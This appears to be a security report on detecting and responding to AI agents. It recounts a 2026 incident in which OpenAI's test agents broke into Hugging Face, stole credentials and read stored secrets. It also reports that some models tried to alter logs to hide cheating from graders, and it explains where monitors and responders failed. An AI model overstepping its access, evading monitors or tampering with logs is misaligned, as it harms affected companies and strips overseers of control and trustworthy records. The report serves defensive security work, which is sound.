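|---|---|---|
| A server program starts a shell or a downloader | Suspicious Child Execution via Web Server | The first secrets leaked about 11 hours before the first known command ran |
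| A process collects credentials | Environment Variable Secret Collection | Hugging Face's own program read the first secrets |
| Someone uses the stolen credentials | Kubernetes Rapid Secret GET Activity Against Multiple Objects | The team must already be collecting the cluster's audit logs |
| A process contacts an unusual destination | DNS Request to Suspicious File Upload/Download Service | The agents also exchanged data through Hugging Face's own site |

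The mapping is useful as a checklist, and the rules plausibly cover much of the intrusion, since the techniques were old. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* says none of the main steps would have surprised a security tester in 2015. Akamai sells security products too, but Hugging Face also calls the individual weaknesses familiar.

Elastic wrote its list of rules after the intrusion, when it already knew what the intruder had done, so the list can't show that the rules would have fired on Hugging Face's machines. Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage, and it describes the list as a checklist, not a replay of Hugging Face's data. It also ran the intrusion through its own tool for connecting alerts, but with mock data built from the published accounts. That data didn't include the months of unrelated alerts that a real team would have had alongside the attack.

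Elastic's rules for coding assistants and other AI programs would probably have helped little at Hugging Face, because the malicious commands came from a data-processing program and the agents ran on other companies' machines. Its rules for servers and Kubernetes are a better fit for this kind of intrusion.

Even if every suitable rule had fired, someone would still have had to respond to the alerts. Hugging Face already had alerts that nobody had connected, and dozens more at the same low priority could have made that problem worse. Elastic's rule that evaluates all the alerts on one machine together is closer to what Hugging Face lacked.

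Elastic also reports how Hugging Face's responders could tell that an agent was at work. The agent repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled steps with malformed commands, and searched for the names of benchmarks. Elastic advises analysts to use these signs as context for other alerts, not as alerts on their own.

### Four ways monitoring can fail

A security team can miss an intrusion because it has no record of it, no rule raises an alert, nobody responds adequately to an alert, or nobody connects records that would be alarming together. The evidence differs between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

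| Failure | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Little evidence of this | Unclear |
| No alert | Yes, apparently from 8 July until the 19th | No, several tools produced signals |
| An alert without an adequate response | Yes, on 27 June, and partly on 5 July | Probably, over the weekend of 11 and 12 July |
| Records that nobody connected | Yes, from May until 20 July | Yes, during the intrusion |

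OpenAI's investigators could date many of the agents' actions to the minute, and they later reviewed the models' reasoning in millions of past runs, so missing records were not the company's main problem. Some models had tried to erase or alter their own message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders, but OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately used. The company is now adding sensors to its research machines, which suggests its records of processes and files had gaps.

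OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning, but had mostly applied it to internal coding work and not to research tests. As a result, no monitor was checking the tests' session records for this kind of behaviour between 8 and 19 July. More logging alone would not have fixed this, because the failure was in alerting.

The response to the 27 June alert is the clearest example of an inadequate one. People investigated the alert, but the test continued. The response on 5 July was better but still left the agents free to try again.

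Hugging Face's failure to respond is hard to separate from its failure to connect records. If each alert looked minor, a responder may have had no good reason to get up at night for any one of them. The new paging might have brought someone in on Saturday if the system had combined the alerts into a single serious one. It is unclear whether Hugging Face also lacked records, because so much of its reconstruction relied on logs from the agents' base.

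Neither company alone could have made the final link between the intrusion and OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, and OpenAI had found Hugging Face's credentials. The companies could have compared this evidence during the customer enquiry a few days earlier, but OpenAI didn't yet have a reason to suspect its own agents.

### OpenAI's lessons and its critics

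OpenAI's main security conclusion is that no single control is enough, so prevention, detection and response each need several independent controls. Its own case supports this. On 19 July, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert less than three hours earlier. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials, but if they had, a company with only that tool could have lost the ability to track them.

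OpenAI plans a common monitoring standard for all its research systems, covering identities, networks and cluster controls. It is adding decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them. It has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

OpenAI claims that this reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI, like Elastic, is testing a detector on an attack it already understands. It gives no false-alarm rate, and that rate is hard to keep low in hacking tests because the agents are assigned to find a way past security. In experiments OpenAI calls preliminary, a separate OpenAI system that reviews agents' riskier actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it was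 tested on.

OpenAI's responders knew about the agents' activity on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. That was already more than a day's warning, so paging them earlier would have helped only if they had responded differently.

In Dandotia's *When the agent escapes*, two outside critics, the security specialists Dan Guido and Jake Williams, treat the incident as a failure of containment. Williams argues that a model able to do this was never properly isolated. They have a good case, and looser containment also makes detection harder. In a fully closed environment, any outside connection is grounds for an alarm. OpenAI allowed some tests limited web access and gave many of them access to the package server, so its analysts had to tell permitted connections from forbidden ones.

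Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* concludes that companies can't see enough of what agents do. That fits the unmonitored reasoning at OpenAI but not the port sweep, which the responders saw and understood. noze puts more weight on ordinary mistakes with accounts at Hugging Face, where one stolen credential gave administrator access to several clusters.

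It is easier to check what happened than what the new monitoring would have caught. A comparison by breached.company finds that four published accounts agree on the forensic evidence. One of them is by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which worked on site without payment. The claim about the reasoning monitor comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI's new rule for responders addresses the events of 27 June more directly than the monitor does. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders of 27 June would have had to stop the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July, the two 30-minute periods would have ended at 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets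 at 14:43.

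## How can a security team close the gaps and check that they are closed?

A security team should start with the few machines that many people share. The team should assign each one an owner and limit what it can connect to before adding sensors and detections. A gap is closed only when the team has staged a harmless attack on that kind of machine, an alert has appeared, and someone has responded in time. The plan should cover response as well as software installation, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both had alerts in the summer of 2026 and responded badly to them.

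### Coverage at the invented company

Suppose the invented company checks its 330 AI hosts against the four levels of monitoring.

| Level | All 330 AI hosts | The 10 inference machines | The other 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In the inventory | 240 (73%) | 9 (90%) | 231 (72%) |
| 2. Carries a sensor | 200 (61%) | 2 (20%) | 198 (62%) |
| 3. Forwards its records | 90 (27%) | 1 (10%) | 89 (28%) |
| 4. Has a tested detection | 60 (18%) | 0 (0%) | 60 (19%) |

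The inference machines do better than average at level 1 and much worse at every other level. This barely shows in the overall figures because inference machines make up only 3% of the total. Installing sensors on the eight that lack them would raise level 2 coverage from 61% to 63%. Sensors on 30 more laptops would raise it to 70%. A manager with a single target would therefore choose the laptops, even though one inference machine may handle prompts from dozens of laptops.

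The company should set a separate target for each kind of host, and it can use the table to decide what to fix first. Across all hosts, the largest drop is at level 3, where only 45% of the machines with a sensor forward their records. Coverage of the inference machines drops at an earlier level, because seven of the nine listed have no sensor.

A real company wouldn't know that it had 330 AI hosts. It might divide by the 240 in its inventory instead, which would put level 2 coverage at 83%, but that figure would fall whenever someone found another machine. The team can estimate the true total the way ecologists count fish in a lake, by searching a second time without using the inventory. If that search finds 110 AI hosts and 80 of them are already listed, the inventory probably contains about 80/110 of all AI hosts, and the total is about 240 × 110/80 = 330. The estimate is too low if the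 inventory and the second search tend to miss the same machines, which is likely for agents inside WSL 2.

### The order of work

1. Assign an owner to each AI host.
2. Restrict egress and require authentication.
3. Install endpoint sensors where they run.
4. Forward application and session records off the machine.
5. Write a few detections.
6. Decide who answers alerts at night and at weekends.

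The invented company should complete all six steps for its 10 inference machines and 20 shared tool servers before it finishes the laptops. These 30 hosts are 9% of its AI hosts, and a small team can know each one.

Assigning an owner to each machine comes first because every later step needs someone who can make decisions about it. The owner knows which connections are normal, can approve a restart, and can tell an analyst whether a strange job is legitimate. Each owner needs a deputy to cover holidays.

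Egress limits and authentication come before sensors because they prevent some harm even when nobody is watching. They also make later monitoring more useful. If a model server may contact only five addresses, a blocked connection to a sixth is worth an alert, and if a tool server checks callers' identities, its log can include their names. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that permits only specific addresses and access methods. This suits a server with a narrow job but would disrupt work on a developer's laptop, which contacts new sites all day. The proxy also can't stop an intruder from sending data through a permitted site, as the agents did with Hugging Face's own site.

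The team should first try a sensor on one GPU node and have the node's owner compare its speed before and after. If the sensor doesn't support the node's kernel, the team can temporarily rely on flow records and the Linux audit log, but should set an end date for the exception.

For the fourth step, *Priority logs for SIEM/SOAR ingestion*, from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, strongly discourages companies from using the SIEM to store all their logs. It recommends collecting logs centrally and sending the SIEM only those that serve a security purpose, starting with logs from endpoint sensors and then network devices. For AI hosts, the full text of sessions could go to a restricted store, while the SIEM receives tool calls, settings changes and sensor events.

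Five detections would make a reasonable start:

- An agent's settings or list of tool servers changes outside an approved update.
- A model server starts a shell or contacts a new address.
- A laptop calls a shared tool that it has never used before.
- A process started by an agent creates a scheduled job or background service.
- An AI host stops sending records.

Even five rules can create a lot of work. If each rule raises a false alarm on one machine in 100 every day, the invented company will get about 16 false alarms a day, or nearly three hours of checking at ten minutes each. The team should run each rule for a few weeks without sending alerts, and adjust it before it can page anyone.

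The company has to decide who covers nights and weekends before the first rule goes live. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time staff, even before counting holidays. A smaller company can have people on call instead and set the sensor to isolate a machine automatically after one or two very reliable alerts. Whoever is on call needs the authority to isolate a machine without waiting for its owner.

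### What official guidance asks for

The broadest official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends that companies decide who is accountable for each agent system, keep a registry of agents, and regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. It also recommends logging prompts, tool calls, memory and actions, and giving agents no write access to those logs.

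They also want a person to approve any request to delete logs. In one of their examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install security patches and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent installs the patches and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both.

Some of the advice is hard to apply to coding agents. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most work on a company's source code. They also suggest having a human approve outbound network connections. That could work for a server agent that rarely contacts anything new, but a developer using a coding agent would soon approve every request without reading it.

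For tool servers, the NSA's guidance recommends logging every tool and model call with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. An analyst can later use the hash to check whether a stored result has changed, without needing a second copy, but can't use it to see what the result contained if nobody kept the original.

*Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, from ASD's ACSC, ranks 16 sources of logs on an ordinary company network. None of them is an AI host, so the team should rank each of its own AI machines by what an intruder could reach from it. User computers are tenth, but a laptop whose agent holds deployment keys has more in common with the build and secret-management systems in seventh place. An inference machine could count as a critical system (first), another critical server (fourth) or a data repository (eighth).

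| Guidance | Tool servers | Inference machines | How long to keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC, on agents | Approved lists of tools, and logs of their use | A passing mention | No period |
| NSA, on MCP | Detailed advice | Logs of model calls, but no separate advice | No period |
| ASD's ACSC, on event logging | Absent from its ranking | Absent from its ranking | Depends on risk; discovery can take 18 months |

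The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, offers little help here. Errico and colleagues find no specific controls in it for monitoring tool calls as they happen, and Shen and colleagues describe it as a guide to governance that doesn't list operational threats. This is unsurprising because the framework is older than MCP. The agencies' agent guidance refers readers to a different NIST document, on zero trust, which is good advice for a company with open tool servers. Under zero trust, a system checks every request instead of trusting whatever is on the internal network.

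The lack of advice on inference machines leaves only a partial gap, because most of them are Linux servers with a narrow range of tasks, and ordinary server guidance covers their logins, processes and connections. That guidance doesn't cover who called the model, which model files the server loaded or who used its control functions, so the company has to record these itself.

### A minimum set of records

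No official document gives a minimum for each kind of AI host. The table below lists suggested minimums, based on the guidance and on the attacks described earlier.

| Kind of host | From the sensor or operating system | From the application |
|---|---|---|
| Agent host | New processes and their parents, connections, new scheduled jobs, changes to agent settings and instruction files | The user's request, each tool call with its arguments and result, the model's address, a session ID and the process ID |
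| Tool server | Logins, new processes, connections, changes to the server's code | The user and agent behind each call, the tool and its arguments, a hash of the tool's description and of the result, refused requests |
| Inference machine | Logins, new processes, connections, changes to model files and start-up settings | The caller, a request ID, the model, the number of tokens, and every use of a control function |

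Inference machines don't need to keep prompts if the session records or a gateway already store them. A second copy would take up storage and give an intruder another place to find them.

Every record also needs the machine's identity and an accurate time. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend one time standard, preferably UTC, for all systems. Without it, an analyst may place the agent's web request before the ticket that caused it. The agencies also recommend automatically converting logs to a consistent format, which matters for session files because vendors can change their format in any update.

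### Testing with harmless events

The machine's owner should agree to each test beforehand, and at least one person on duty should know about it, so that the test doesn't turn into a real emergency.

| Kind of host | Harmless event | What the alert should report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent host | A test document tells an agent to open a decoy key file | An agent read the decoy |
| Agent host | An administrator adds a dummy tool server to the agent's settings | The settings changed |
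| Tool server | A test laptop calls a harmless tool for the first time | A new caller used the tool |
| Inference machine | A test copy of the model server starts a shell that prints the date | The model server started a shell |
| Inference machine | The machine tries to contact a company-owned address outside its permitted list | The firewall blocked a new destination |

The agent in the decoy test may ignore the instruction, in which case the absence of an alert doesn't show whether the detection works. Before marking the detection as failed, the tester has to check the session record to confirm that the agent opened the file.

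The team should record the time of each stage, because a single total doesn't show what to improve. An invented test early on a Sunday might go like this:

| Stage | Time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the decoy file | 03:10 | |
| The record reaches the SIEM | 03:52 | 42 minutes |
| The alert appears | 03:56 | 4 minutes |
| Someone opens the alert | 05:01 | 65 minutes |
| That person isolates the laptop | 05:19 | 18 minutes |

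The response took 129 minutes. A faster detection rule could save at most four of them. Collecting records every five minutes instead of every hour would save at least 37, and a pager that wakes someone could save most of another 65 minutes. The team should report its slowest results and keep weekends separate, because a good average on weekday afternoons is little evidence of a fast response on a Sunday morning.

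A few successful tests are weak evidence that a detection is reliable. A detection that works in five tests out of five could still miss up to 45% of identical events, at 95% confidence. After 20 successes out of 20, the upper limit is 14%. Even then, the team has tested only the events it thought of, and an intruder may do something else. It helps if people who didn't write the rules design some of the tests.

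Test results also go out of date. An update to the agent, the sensor or the SIEM can break a detection without causing an error. The company could rate a type of host at level 4 only if its detection passed a test in the past 90 days, and repeat the test after any major update.

### Machines that stop reporting

An AI host that sends no records may be switched off, broken or under an intruder's control. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend regular checks on the health of the most important log sources. A server that runs all day is easy to check, since ten minutes without records is enough to justify an alert.

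Laptops are harder to monitor for missing records because people close them. At the invented company, a rule that only checked for missing records would raise hundreds of alerts every evening. A better rule would also check the company's DNS log. If the log shows a laptop looking up a model provider while no session records arrive from it, the laptop is awake and its collector probably isn't working.

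A regular signal from the log-forwarding program shows only that the program is running. The program may be reading an empty file because the model server now writes its log somewhere else. The team can catch this by sending a recognisable test request to each server once a day and checking that the matching log line reaches the SIEM.

### Responding to a compromised AI host

New Business, relaying advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that response plans cover agents that fail, are misused or get out of control. This is wider than a normal plan for intruders. Cutting off an intruder usually ends the immediate danger, but an agent that found its own way around a restriction may do so again when given the same task, as OpenAI's agents did after responders replaced the compromised package server.

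To isolate the machine, the responder should cut its network connections but leave it switched on, because a restart erases memory and closes any stdio tool servers. If the agent is still deleting or changing files, the responder should also pause its process. ASD (2026) lists a way to interrupt or halt agents among the mechanisms organisations may need. Removing an inference machine from a cluster disrupts any others that share its model, so its owner should decide in advance whether to move the service elsewhere or stop it.

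**Session records** may be the only evidence of why the agent acted, and some agents delete them after a few weeks. The responder should copy the session files, settings, instruction files, memory and list of running processes, along with any copy held by a gateway. Nobody should restart the agent in the affected folder to ask what happened, since it might read the malicious instruction again.

Isolating a machine doesn't stop an intruder who has already copied a key. The team should revoke and replace every credential that the agent's account could read, even if the logs show that only one was stolen, starting with keys that can create other keys. If a theft is in progress, a second person should start replacing credentials while the first is still isolating the machine. The team also has to check each service's sign-in logs for use of the old keys.

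The team should rebuild a compromised machine from a trusted image, because cleaning it by hand is risky and could miss something the intruder left. The image must date from before the intrusion and have fixed package versions. The team should check model files against known good hashes before copying them back, and discard the old machine's package cache.

**A security team can review the agent's configuration and memory.** A rebuilt laptop can become compromised again as soon as the developer restores her files. Canale and Soulis point out that agents read tool-server settings from the user's profile and often from individual projects, but their detector reads only the profile. A reviewer has to check the profile, the projects and any memory that the provider stores with the user's account. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions so that a company can return an agent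 to a known good state.

The team should then search for other agents that used the same tool server or read the same document, since the intruder may have reached several laptops by the same route. Repeating the relevant test on the rebuilt machine will show whether its monitoring is working again.

### Privacy and storage

A central store of session records can expose customers' details, passwords and employees' private questions. The company should remove secrets from the records and limit access to them, as Uber does, and should also log investigators' searches. It should promise not to use the records to judge employees' performance, because employees who expect that have a good reason to avoid the monitored agent.

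Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that companies can take up to 18 months to discover an incident and that some malware stays on a network for 70 to 200 days before causing obvious harm. One compromise is to keep the full text for 200 days and a shorter record of tool calls, callers and times for 18 months. An analyst who discovers an intrusion after a year could see which tools the agent called but might not know why.

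Storage costs depend on what the company saves. Suppose each of the 300 developers runs ten sessions per working day, and each session ends with 100,000 tokens, or about 400 KB of text. Saving every session once takes 1.2 GB a day and about 450 GB over 18 months, which fits on one ordinary disk. If the company logs every request in full instead, and each session has 100 requests that each resend the conversation so far, the total is about 50 times larger, or 23 TB. Many SIEM vendors charge by volume, so logging every request could be expensive. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about large, repetitive logs and recommend storage-efficient methods, of which saving each session once is the most obvious.

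### Will blocking drive agents out of sight?

Employees may hide their use of AI if it is banned. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules and 61% had avoided revealing their use. They also cite a model of company policies in which banning AI left almost as much risk as the baseline approach.

Neither result proves that blocking causes people to hide what they use. The survey covered AI tools in general, and people may hide their use because they fear looking lazy or replaceable. The model's result depends on its assumed numbers. But the concern is reasonable for developers, who can replace a blocked product with a home-made script that is much harder to find.

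The company should therefore offer an approved agent that works well before it blocks others. It can be strict on servers, where there is rarely a good reason for an unexpected agent, and more lenient on laptops. Canale and Soulis also describe a study of 27 unapproved systems that companies had discovered. Some companies shut down or replaced the systems, while others kept them and had the IT department or a business team manage them. More developers will register their useful scripts if they know that doing so can lead to support instead of a ban.
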